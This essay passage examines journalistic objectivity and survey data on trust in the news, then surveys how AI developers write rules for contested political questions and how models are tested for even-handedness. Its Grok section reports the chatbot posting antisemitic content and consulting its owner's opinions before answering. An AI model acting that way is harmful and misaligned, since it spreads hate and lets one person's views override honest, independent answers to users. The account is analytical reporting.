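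The report also has to include the evidence, so that a reader could cross out "racist" and still see why the outlet used it. The fourth version of the tweet story did this, but NPR's newscasts did not. When there is no room for the evidence, a reporter can drop the label and keep the most important fact. In July 2019, that was that Trump had told native-born Americans to go back to other countries, which is short enough to say in a newscast.

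Equal application is the hardest condition to meet, and Woods was right to insist on it. The AP's definition refers to "people of another race" without specifying which race, so a newsroom that uses it must be willing to apply the label to a Black activist who says that white people are born inferior. Some activists define racism so that only a group with power can commit it. A newspaper may adopt that definition if it says so, but it must judge Trump and the activist by the same definition.

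The attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, tested the AP's rule on "riot" about three months after the AP had changed it. Al Tompkins wrote in Poynter (2021) that readers would rightly compare the words reporters chose that day with those they had used for other protests. He went through the AP's terms, found that "unrest" was "not near enough", and settled on "riot" because the crowd was violent and out of control. He also wrote that there had been riots during the mostly peaceful Black Lives Matter protests. Both count as riots under the AP's definition. But the AP's worry about distracting from protesters' grievances will lead editors to use the word inconsistently, because they will be more anxious to protect grievances they share.

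A stated reason can also keep an editor consistent under political pressure. In January 2025, after Trump renamed Denali and the Gulf of Mexico, the AP adopted "Mount McKinley" but kept "Gulf of Mexico". Poynter reported the AP's explanation that a president has authority over the mountain's name, while the gulf's name is used around the world. People who disliked one decision could check whether the AP had applied the same reasoning to the other.

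These conditions work best for a single statement that readers can see in full. They work less well for a person, as the AP recognised, or for a policy. "Racial discrimination" could mean that officials treat people differently because of race, or that a neutral rule leaves one race worse off, and Kendi and Hume would disagree about which counts. A reporter covering a school-funding formula that gives mostly Black districts less money can publish the amounts per pupil, find out who designed the formula and ask what they were told about its effects. If the documents show that the designers wanted those districts to get less, "racist" is the accurate word. If they show only the gap, the reporter should print it and say that she found no evidence of why it arose.

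## What surveys and experiments say about public trust

Both camps claim that their kind of reporting would earn the public's trust. Woods wanted NPR to drop the word "racist" mainly because he feared for the network's credibility, and Greenberg thinks the AP's reputation for impartiality helped the country through the 2020 election count. Lowery points out that many Black Americans already distrusted the press in the 1960s. Polls can test parts of these claims by showing when trust fell and among whom, but they are much worse at explaining why it fell.

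### Whether every side deserves equal coverage

In early 2022 Pew Research Center asked journalists and the public whether journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, or whether every side does not always deserve it. According to *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’*, 55 percent of journalists but only 22 percent of the public said every side does not always deserve equal coverage. Seventy-six percent of the public said journalists should always strive for it.

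For the public, Pew surveyed 9,388 adults from a standing panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Nobody has a complete list of American journalists, so Pew compiled more than 160,000 names from commercial databases and other lists, and 11,889 journalists completed the survey. This makes the figure for journalists less certain, but a 33-point gap is too large for the sampling to explain.

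The meaning of the gap is less clear. Pew asked about balance, not objectivity or moral clarity, and even Marty Baron, who defends objectivity but not false balance, would presumably have sided with the 55 percent. The question also named no issue, so someone who wants equal coverage may be thinking of the two parties' tax plans and might answer differently about a man who says the Sandy Hook massacre never happened.

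Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want equal coverage, by 87 to 68 percent, but large majorities of both parties wanted it, as did 71 percent of adults under 30. Pew's analysis doesn't divide the public by race, which is a limitation here because Lowery's argument is largely about whether Black and white readers see fairness differently.

Among people with little or no trust in the news, 84 percent wanted equal coverage, compared with 66 percent of those with a great deal or a fair amount of trust. This helps the defenders of objectivity, because the readers newsrooms most need to win back want balance. Some of the difference probably reflects party, since Republicans trust the news less and want balance more. The finding also doesn't show that these readers would believe a balanced newspaper.

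Pew found that 63 percent of journalists under 30 thought some sides didn't deserve equal coverage, while those aged 50 and over split evenly. Emilio Garcia-Ruiz of the *San Francisco Chronicle* had spoken of a consensus among younger journalists against objectivity. "Consensus" seems too strong, since 37 percent of the youngest group favoured equal coverage, though Pew's question was narrower than objectivity as a whole.

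### When trust fell, and among whom

Since 1972, Gallup has used the same question to measure how much trust people have in the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly". The share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was 68 percent in 1972 and 72 percent in 1976. Gallup then stopped asking until 1997, when the share was 53 percent. It fell to 44 percent in 2004 and 32 percent in 2016, and had recovered to 41 percent by 2019.

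Trust in the news media had fallen 31 points from its peak before *Times* staff objected on Twitter to Tom Cotton's op-ed, and it hardly changed that summer. A Gallup poll conducted from August 31 to September 13, 2020, found trust at 40 percent. The share of Republicans with no trust at all rose by ten points, to 58 percent. Some of them may have been reacting to the newsroom revolts, but the poll also took place during a pandemic and two months before a presidential election.

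The figures by party are more informative than the total. The table gives the percentage of each group with a great deal or a fair amount of trust.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32 | 51 | 14 |
| 2019 | 41 | 69 | 15 |
| 2020 | 40 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 36 | 68 | 11 |
| 2024 | 31 | 54 | 12 |
| 2025 | 28 | 51 | 8 |
| 2026 | 33 | 50 | 22 |

Truthdig's *Information or Disinformation?* reports that Republicans' trust in the media fell from 32 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2016, and that Gallup attributed the drop partly to attacks on the press by Republican leaders and conservative pundits. Their trust had been slipping before that. Axios (2020) gives averages of 36 percent under George W. Bush and nearly 30 percent under Barack Obama.

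Republican trust in the media barely changed between 2020 and 2024. The whole decline came from Democrats and independents, with trust among independents falling from 36 to 27 percent. This counts against the view that moral clarity drove conservatives away after 2020, although Republican trust was already so low that the poll could barely have detected a further loss.

The Democrats' decline is harder to explain. According to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, their trust stayed at or above 68 percent from 2017 to 2022, then fell to 58 percent in 2023. Their trust would not be expected to fall if newsrooms had simply begun telling them what they wanted to hear. Some may have disliked the new tone and others may have found the press too timid, but Gallup's question doesn't cover their reasons. By 2024, 31 percent of Democrats under 30 trusted the media, compared with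 74 percent of those 65 and older.

Republican trust then jumped to 22 percent in 2026, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes most of the overall rise to Republicans. Part of the jump could be noise, because the party samples are small. Gallup's 2021 poll, for instance, included 326 Republicans among its 1,005 respondents. It also seems unlikely that any change in how journalists write could have nearly tripled Republican trust in twelve months.

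Pew's own surveys support the idea of a recovery in trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 50 percent of Republicans had "a lot" or "some" trust in the information they get from national news organizations, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Among Democrats, the share rose from 69 to 73 percent.

This series gives more support to the view that 2020 damaged trust. Republican trust fell from 49 percent in November 2019 to 35 percent in June 2021, while Democratic trust slipped only from 81 to 78 percent. But Republican trust had already fallen 15 points in the four months before November 2019, well before George Floyd was killed. The later drop also spans the pandemic, a disputed election and the attack on the Capitol, and Republican trust has since regained all 14 points. Democratic trust is now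 eight points below its November 2019 level.

In the same month, Pew put trust among all adults at 62 percent and Gallup put it at 33 percent. iMediaEthics' *Low trust in the Media?* traces such gaps to how the questions are worded. Having "some" trust in information is a lower bar than believing that the media report fully, accurately and fairly.

"Mass media" is also a vague term. Sara Yeo, a professor of communication, said in UPR's *'Mass media' probably doesn't mean what it used to anymore* (2026) that in 1972 it meant a few television channels, a few radio stations and a newspaper, but that people who hear it now may think of social media. If so, part of the fifty-year decline in trust could reflect a change in what people are judging.

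But Gallup also asks about newspapers and television news by name, and confidence in both has fallen sharply. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers fell from 51 percent in 1979 to 17 percent in June 2026. For television news, it fell from 46 percent in 1993 to 14 percent. Those terms have changed meaning much less, so the loss of trust is mostly real. Americans have lost confidence in many institutions over that time, but Gallup's *Five Key Insights Into Americans' Views of the News Media* shows that confidence in the news fell further than confidence in the government or in the other institutions Gallup has tracked since 1993.

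### Whether Americans share journalists' values

Perhaps people distrust journalists because they don't want what journalists are trying to provide. The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC polling centre, tested this by asking Americans about five values: oversight of powerful people, factualism (a commitment to facts), giving a voice to the less powerful, social criticism and transparency. Its report *Most of the Public Doesn’t Fully Embrace Key Principles of Journalism* (2021) found that only 11 percent fully endorsed all five.

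MediaPost's *Study* reports that factualism was the most popular value, at 67 percent, and that social criticism, the belief that reporting a society's problems helps to improve it, was the least popular, at 29 percent. If that ranking is right, it favours the defenders of objectivity, because they appeal mainly to factualism, while Lowery's programme also relies on social criticism and on giving a voice to the vulnerable.

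However, the ranking depends on some odd scoring. Nieman Lab (2021) noticed that 74 percent of the 2,272 respondents agreed that it was important to "offer a voice to the voiceless" and 4 percent disagreed, but the researchers reported that half of Americans supported this value. Similarly, 69 percent agreed with a statement about transparency and 9 percent disagreed, but the researchers reported support for transparency at 44 percent. Judging by the raw answers, Americans like what journalists say they are doing much more than the headline implied.

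The Media Insight Project also compared people's answers with their moral instincts, using five that social psychologists have studied. It concluded that unease about journalism's values had more to do with these instincts than with party politics. That may help explain why reporters and their critics so often misunderstand each other. A reporter who exposes a police department's misconduct believes he is serving the public, but a reader who puts a high value on respect for authority may find the story offensive even if it gives both sides in neutral language.

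Most Americans in both parties see value in news organizations criticizing politicians. In August 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,166 adults whether such criticism keeps political leaders from doing things they shouldn't or keeps them from doing their job. *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) reports that 80 percent chose the first answer, including 73 percent of Republicans, even with a Republican in the White House. The question doesn't measure whether Americans want news organizations to call the president's tweets racist.

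### What Black Americans say about the news

Lowery claims that conventional news fails Black readers in particular. Pew Research Center's *Black Americans’ Experiences With News* (2023) offers good evidence that many of them agree. Pew surveyed 4,742 Black adults in February and March 2023, and 63 percent said that news about Black people was often more negative than news about other groups. The complaint was common among young and old, men and women, and supporters of both parties.

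Half of Black Americans surveyed said news coverage of Black people often lacked important information, and 43 percent said it largely stereotyped them, according to Axios' *Black Americans see bias in media despite changes, survey says* (2023). Thirty-nine percent said they saw racist or racially insensitive news about Black people extremely or fairly often, and another 41 percent said they sometimes did. Pew Research Center's *Black Americans are more likely than others to say they see problematic coverage* found that people of other races were less likely to report seeing such news, as Lowery would expect.

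Axios concluded that the promises newsrooms made after Floyd's murder had done little to change Black Americans' opinion of the press. The survey can't quite show this because it measured opinion only in 2023, with no 2019 figure for comparison.

The remedies respondents favoured only partly match the moral-clarity programme. Among those who saw racist coverage at least sometimes, 64 percent thought that educating all journalists about issues affecting Black people would be highly effective, according to NABJ Chicago's *Pew Report Finds 63% of Black Americans Say News Coverage About Black People*. Fifty-four percent said the same of quoting more Black sources, 53 percent of hiring more Black newsroom leaders and 44 percent of hiring more Black journalists. The most popular remedy therefore did not require newsrooms to change their staff. Black Americans were also split on whether journalists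 should advocate for Black people when covering them, with 48 percent considering it important.

Black readers can complain about the mainstream press without having given up on it. Gallup (2021) found that about 45 percent of non-white respondents trusted the mass media, compared with 32 percent of white respondents. Party affiliation may explain most of that gap, and "non-white" covers many groups besides Black Americans. Still, a person can believe a newspaper's account of an election and resent how it writes about her neighbourhood, and a single question about trust doesn't separate the two attitudes.

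### Henley's *The Trust Spiral* and Kennedy's reply

The Canadian journalist Tara Henley, whose summary of Lowery's views greatly annoyed him, published her book *The Trust Spiral* in 2026. It grew out of an essay of the same name (Henley 2024), which opens with the staff of a New York public radio programme the day after Trump's election in 2016. One of the hosts asked whether they should act "as leaders of a movement for truth and justice" or pull back and observe.

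Henley thinks too many journalists chose the movement. In *Why The Media Needs Objectivity*, a summary of the book's themes, she argues that reporters relaxed their standards first when covering Trump and then generally. Some, for example, stopped asking the subjects of hostile articles for comment and quietly edited their mistakes instead of publishing corrections. She says this led to errors, including on the laboratory-leak theory and pandemic school closures, and served the politics of a small educated minority. (Pew estimates that progressive activists make up about 6 percent of Americans.) She thinks the public noticed, and cites a Reuters Institute finding that 74 percent of people around the world prefer news that gives a range of views and lets them make up their own minds.

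Henley's account can't be right about what started the decline in the United States, where Gallup's figure had dropped from 72 to 40 percent before Trump's first campaign began. She could say that abandoning objectivity made a bad situation worse, and she accepts that layoffs and closures had already weakened the press. Her dates fit Canada better. Overall trust there has fallen almost 20 points since 2018, to 39 percent, though the pandemic happened in the same years.

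Her claim that activism produces more errors needs a count of errors from before and after newsrooms took it up, which she doesn't supply. Journalists have certainly made bad mistakes since 2016, but the *Times*'s ninety-one reports of Bolshevik collapse and the stories about Saddam Hussein's weapons came from newsrooms that believed in objectivity.

Kennedy, in *Book Review*, objects mainly to what Henley leaves out. He thinks her account of James Bennet's fall omits the important fact that days before the op-ed, Cotton had called for "no quarter" for violent protesters, a military term that means killing people who surrender. Apparently nobody at the *Times* asked Cotton about it. Kennedy grants that the staff's reaction now looks overwrought.

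Kennedy's larger objection is that people still trust the outlets they use. A 2025 Pew survey found that more than 60 percent of Democrats trusted each of the three big broadcast networks, CNN and PBS. More than 60 percent of Republicans trusted Fox News, but no more than 40 percent trusted any other outlet. He concludes that the apparent loss of trust is due more to a fragmented audience than to a real overall decline. A Republican who tells Gallup he distrusts the media is probably thinking of CNN rather than the channel he watches every night.

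That correction is useful but goes too far. Confidence has fallen even when polls ask about newspapers and television news by name, and people trust the outlets they use less than Kennedy suggests. In a CNN poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026, 55 percent said there was nobody they trusted to tell them about politics, according to Mediaite's *Over Half of Americans Say They Don't Trust Any Political News Source*. Fox News was the outlet named most often, by 5 percent. Asking people to name one trusted source is a demanding test, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that audiences are content with their favourite channels.

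Fragmentation also doesn't refute Henley, who could reply that Republicans left the older outlets because of their coverage. She and Kennedy want very similar things from journalists. He praises her final plea for curiosity, fairness and thoroughness, and his example of good objectivity is Palmer Hoyt of the *Denver Post*. Hoyt told his managing editor that when Joseph McCarthy made a wild accusation, the paper should remind readers how many of his earlier charges had proved impossible to support, an instruction Lowery would surely approve of too.

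### Subscribers and splintered audiences

Kennedy attributes the slant Henley dislikes to news organisations' growing dependence on money from their audience, much as Ben Smith did in 2020. At the *Times* and NPR, the loudest members of that audience are liberals who complain that the coverage of Trump is too soft. On this view, the search for paying readers causes both moral clarity and conservatives' distrust.

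In Pew's survey of journalists, views on equal coverage varied with the outlet's audience. Of those who said their outlet had a left-leaning audience, 69 percent thought that some sides didn't deserve equal coverage, compared with 42 percent of those with a right-leaning audience. Those with a mixed audience were evenly split. Audiences may influence journalists' views, but left-leaning readers may also seek out newsrooms that already think this way, and journalists may look for jobs where their opinions are normal.

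Newspapers' reliance on subscription revenue may help explain how the *Times* changed around 2020, but it doesn't explain why Americans had been losing faith in the press for decades. Gallup's biggest one-year drop in trust, from 54 to 44 percent, came in 2004, when newspapers still earned most of their revenue from advertising. Confidence in television news has also fallen as badly as confidence in newspapers, even though broadcast networks don't depend on subscribers the way newspapers now do.

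The splintering of the audience better fits the timing of the decline in trust. In 1995, 62 percent of Americans told Gallup that they watched the nightly network news every day, but by 2019 only 27 percent did. Daily readership of local newspapers fell from 54 percent in 1999 to 19 percent in 2019. Meanwhile, cable channels, talk radio and websites gave people alternatives, many of which told them not to believe the old outlets. People are also likely to trust a newspaper less when they never read it and hear about it only from its critics. But distrust can also make people stop reading, so the two declines probably reinforced each other.

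The press's own mistakes deserve some of the blame for the loss of trust. Aboubakr Jamaï, a journalist and dean, told CJR's *Trust Issues* (2025) that the American press "never truly recovered" from its coverage before the invasion of Iraq. Trust dropped in 2004, the year after the invasion. Reporters had again relied too heavily on officials, which Lowery and Rosenstiel would both call bad journalism.

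CJR also found people who had turned away because of the neutral style. The author Benjamin Moser complained of "fake objectivity" and of language that obscures what happened. Katherine Maher, who runs NPR, thinks people now want a relationship with a person more than with an institution. This gives some support to Lewis Raven Wallace, who wants reporters to show where they stand. But many of those who have benefited from the change are podcasters like Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson, whose popularity can't be credited to Lowery's six working methods.

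### What an experiment would have to separate

Pew and Gallup ask people about the press in general, so their figures don't isolate the effect of moral clarity on trust. Trust changed at the same time as presidents, technology and the news. To separate these causes, researchers would have to control what people read.

Researchers could randomly give readers one of the four versions of the report on Trump's "go back" tweets, all under the same newspaper's name. If readers found the version with "racist" and the evidence less credible than the version with the evidence alone, the label would be the cause, because nothing else differed. A similar experiment could test the rules about social media by showing half of the readers the reporter's political tweets before everyone reads the same article. Another could vary whether the reporter states which side of a factual dispute is right.

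By the usual statistical standards, such a study would need about 1,600 readers for each version of a report to detect a difference of five percentage points in the share who find it credible. It would need that many from each party to learn whether Republicans and Democrats react differently, which is what the argument is mostly about. An average across both parties could easily hide a gain in one and an equal loss in the other.

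The researchers should also measure what readers learned. Suppose the word "racist" made some Republicans trust the article less but made more readers remember that three of the congresswomen were born in the United States. Woods would probably count that as a failure and Lowery as a success, and the experiment couldn't show which of them was right. Testing one article also wouldn't show how seeing the word every week for five years affects a reader, which is closer to what Woods feared.

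### Trust as a goal

Nechushtai (2026), in *Does Trust Matter?*, argues that journalists' pursuit of trust can be used against them, whereas both camps have so far treated trust as something journalists should want. She interviewed nearly a hundred journalists in several countries and describes how complaints about distrust led newsrooms to cover illiberal movements more favourably. She says seeking approval led journalists in the United States to lend legitimacy to antiscience claims, those in Germany to emphasise race in crime reports, and those in Hungary and Israel to produce "patriotic" stories.

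A politician seems able to win softer coverage by telling his supporters that the press is biased. They tell pollsters that they distrust it, and an editor who wants their trust back softens the coverage of the politician. Interviews with journalists can show that this happens but not how often. They are also weak evidence of whether the softer coverage regained trust, since journalists can't speak for their audience.

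In the autumn of 2024, Jeff Bezos cited Gallup's low figures for trust in the media as a reason for the *Washington Post* to stop endorsing presidential candidates. The poll couldn't support his choice, because Gallup hadn't asked whether endorsements were the reason for people's distrust. The *Columbia Journalism Review* called his conclusion convenient, though he may have meant it sincerely, and a newspaper can do without endorsements.

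Nechushtai's warning applies to Henley, who asks what is democratic about a press that advances the views of a small minority. That question is fair when it concerns opinions, but it would be a bad guide to reporting facts, because a reporter is sometimes the only person in town who knows that a popular sheriff is stealing. The warning applies equally to newsrooms that want to keep the trust of liberal subscribers, who were furious when the *Times* reported what Rod Rosenstein had said about Trump.

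Distrust is still worth listening to when people can say what the press got wrong. Editors can check, for example, whether Black readers are right that stories leave out important information. A general demand that a newspaper become more trusted doesn't identify anything to check, and trying to meet it could lead to false reporting. In 2021, the quickest way to please a majority of Republican voters would have been to report that nobody really knew who had won the election.

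## The rules AI developers set for contested moral questions

In 2019 Dean Baquet admitted that the *Times* had no written standard for calling something racist. Companies that make AI chatbots have had to write standards for contested questions, because people constantly ask chatbots about abortion, policing and Donald Trump, and no editor reads the answers before they appear.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns how to produce replies from huge amounts of text. Its developer influences those replies mainly through further training, which rewards the kind of answer the developer wants, and through the system prompt, instructions the model receives before every conversation. Training takes a long time, but an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

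### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". The part about contested questions dates from February 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default.

The rule on agendas bars ChatGPT from pushing someone towards a view by hiding relevant facts or stressing one side. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* highlighted that refusing to discuss a controversial subject can also count as steering. No equivalent rule stops a newspaper editor from neglecting a subject for years.

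OpenAI defines objectivity differently for different kinds of questions. If someone asks whether the earth is flat, ChatGPT should go by the evidence. On a disputed policy, it should describe the main views and give more attention to those with better support. On moral questions, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural differences without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which ChatGPT must not present as morally ambiguous.

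That exception covers the questions on which nearly everyone agrees. The rule gives less help with most of what journalists argued about in 2020, which falls between slavery and tax policy. In a February 2025 example, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to affirm both that Black lives matter and that all lives matter, and then to explain the two movements. Both statements are true, but people mostly used the second as a retort to the first, which is why the *Philadelphia Inquirer* got into so much trouble for a play on the slogan. ChatGPT's explanation of the movements therefore matters more than the two affirmations.

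Users can change some of these rules. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity as a "user-level" rule, so a user can ask for a one-sided speech for a debating club. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can also adjust these rules, but according to Maginative it may not present the product as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations" (OpenAI, 2025). For example, the model must give a proof of the Pythagorean theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Nobody outside OpenAI can override this fairness rule.

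Another example concerns average SAT scores by ethnicity. OpenAI treats refusing to give them as a violation, because the model would be "unwilling to discuss facts". Its approved answer lists the scores, then says the differences reflect a complex mix of factors, including socioeconomic status and access to good schools. The addition is reasonable, but the user hadn't asked about causes, and a suspicious reader could take the choice of causes as a sign of OpenAI's politics.

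OpenAI decides where these lines go, but for *Collective alignment* (2025) it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. A survey like this can reveal a rule that many people find offensive. But it is a poor way to find out which moral questions have clear answers, because opinion can shift within days, as it did over Cotton's proposal.

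### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude, on January 21, 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. In the web version, *Claude's constitution*, the company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

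Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for what it calls reticence on political and moral controversies. By default, Claude should use neutral rather than loaded words, give balanced information, and generally not volunteer its opinion on divisive issues. If asked directly, Claude may politely decline to share its opinion while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

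Anthropic adds that none of this permits "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". Reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the earth, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people won't like it.

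Anthropic's position is close to A. G. Sulzberger's, but they differ slightly on which questions count as open. Sulzberger would usually treat a question as open if it is seriously contested in politics. Anthropic considers why people disagree, so it can treat even a fierce dispute as closed if one side is wrong about the facts. Both must decide who counts as reasonable, and Anthropic's staff make that decision when they write the constitution and train the model.

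Thick terms are hard to fit into this scheme. Suppose a user asks Claude whether Trump's "go back" tweets were racist. People who agree on the facts may still define racism differently. Claude could say that the tweets meet the AP's definition, explain why, and note that Brit Hume used a narrower one. That answer seems to follow the constitution, and an answer that gave only the facts might too.

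Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with conflicting beliefs. The comparison to a judge refers to the way judges keep quiet about politics outside court. Marty Baron also compared journalists to judges, but for almost the opposite reason, that judges announce a verdict after hearing the evidence.

### What happened to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers people publicly on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Grok's system prompts are public, so outsiders could follow what happened when xAI changed them in the summer of 2025.

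In June, Grok told a user that the right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had instructed Grok to be willing to give "politically incorrect" answers. The evidence about political violence hadn't changed since June, but The Decoder recounts that when the *New York Times* tested the new version, Grok answered that data since 2016 linked the left to more violent incidents.

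Another new instruction told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Lippmann also thought reporters were biased, but a model that discounts newspapers needs another source of information about current events. Grok could search X, where false claims are easy to find.

On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline and apologised. The company blamed an outdated instruction that had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and removed the instructions it considered responsible. The Decoder found that the revised prompt kept the instruction to assume bias in the media and extended it to X.

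Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at Poynter, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". That is probably true of Grok's worst posts, but the *Times*'s tests suggest the effect is limited. By July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. On abortion and discrimination they still leaned left, presumably because a few lines of instructions did not undo what the model had learned in training.

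Users then noticed that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. It said this wasn't "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" (The Decoder, 2025). The company added a line telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

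OpenAI and Anthropic generally ask their models to withhold opinions on contested questions, whereas xAI told Grok to give its "own reasoned perspective". xAI's instructions left Grok to judge which moral questions were settled and which were open. When Musk disliked the result, xAI rewrote the instructions. Grok can't resign or complain to a colleague, as a reporter can after getting new orders from the owner.

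### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on which language models the government may buy. The order requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Models must also be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools that don't manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

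Part of the complaint was justified. Trump's order mentions a model that changed the race of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them, which was a historical error. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Researchers can study whether a city's police stop Black drivers more often than white drivers who behave the same way. LAist put systemic racism on its list of values, and Trump treated the concept as part of an ideology in his order. Both answered a factual question before anyone had looked at a particular case.

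The order does allow developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet the duty to be open about these judgments by disclosing its system prompt or specifications, so a public document like the Model Spec or Claude's constitution could serve as evidence of compliance. The disclosure rule resembles Lowery's proposal that news organisations should say what they value.

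The budget office turned the order into instructions for government agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

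An agency may ask for more, including system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test but sets no passing score. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness in a policy about trust, but an official neutrality test would also raise concerns because the administration would write the questions.

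The agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause on September 28, 2026, after industry criticized two earlier drafts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that gives factual answers and indicates uncertainty. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* adds that the clause applies only where the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying.

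The clause still lets the government run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The phrase "ideological content" is vague. An official could read the sentence about schools and income in OpenAI's SAT example as unsolicited ideology or as context that makes the figures accurate.

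The Pentagon kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that makes compliance mandatory and supplies standard contract language, which officials can adapt to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond after receiving written notice of an offending answer. The line between fact and ideology may therefore depend on which office is buying, and an official may draw it only after someone complains about an answer.

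### Testing whether models follow the rules

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers had models judge whether each reply obeyed the relevant rule, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when judged by its own model. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent, and signs that the exact wording of some rules was responsible for some of these gaps.

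That approach covers every kind of rule, while Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, covers only politics. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides. For example, one prompt might be a request for an essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other a request for an essay on why the Republican approach is better.

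The model answers both separately. A second model then reads the two answers together and judges whether they are equally helpful, using criteria such as depth of argument and quality of evidence. If the Democratic essay has three careful paragraphs and the Republican one is a few bullet points, the pair fails. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass. The second model also records how often the first mentions the other side's arguments and how often it refuses.

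Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, four months after the MechaHitler episode, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. With 1,350 pairs, chance could move a score by about a point, so the top four are nearly level and Llama 4 is clearly behind. The news digest tokenfeed gives scores of 95 and 96 percent for Claude's latest models in 2026, which would be little change.

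Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the main grader, which raises a concern about bias, although the model scored two rivals above itself. According to AINews, Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders. Models may agree more because they apply the instructions more consistently, or because they learned the same habits from similar text. Anthropic has made the test public, so other developers can check the results or improve the test.

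Fortune (2025) placed the release in the context of the Trump administration's campaign over "woke AI". The Decoder suggested that Anthropic was adapting Claude to political demands, citing training that encourages answers respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing fits that suspicion, and Anthropic has an obvious motive because it sells to the government. Still, a test that compares how a model treats the two parties would be useful under any president.

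OpenAI published its own method a month before Anthropic. It wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. These prompts test whether the model takes on an angry user's slant, which Anthropic's pairs mostly don't. For example, one user might ask what the law on abortion is, while another might demand to know why conservatives want to control women.

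A model then grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: presenting political opinions as ChatGPT's own, covering only one side, refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and joining in with the user and making their language stronger. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

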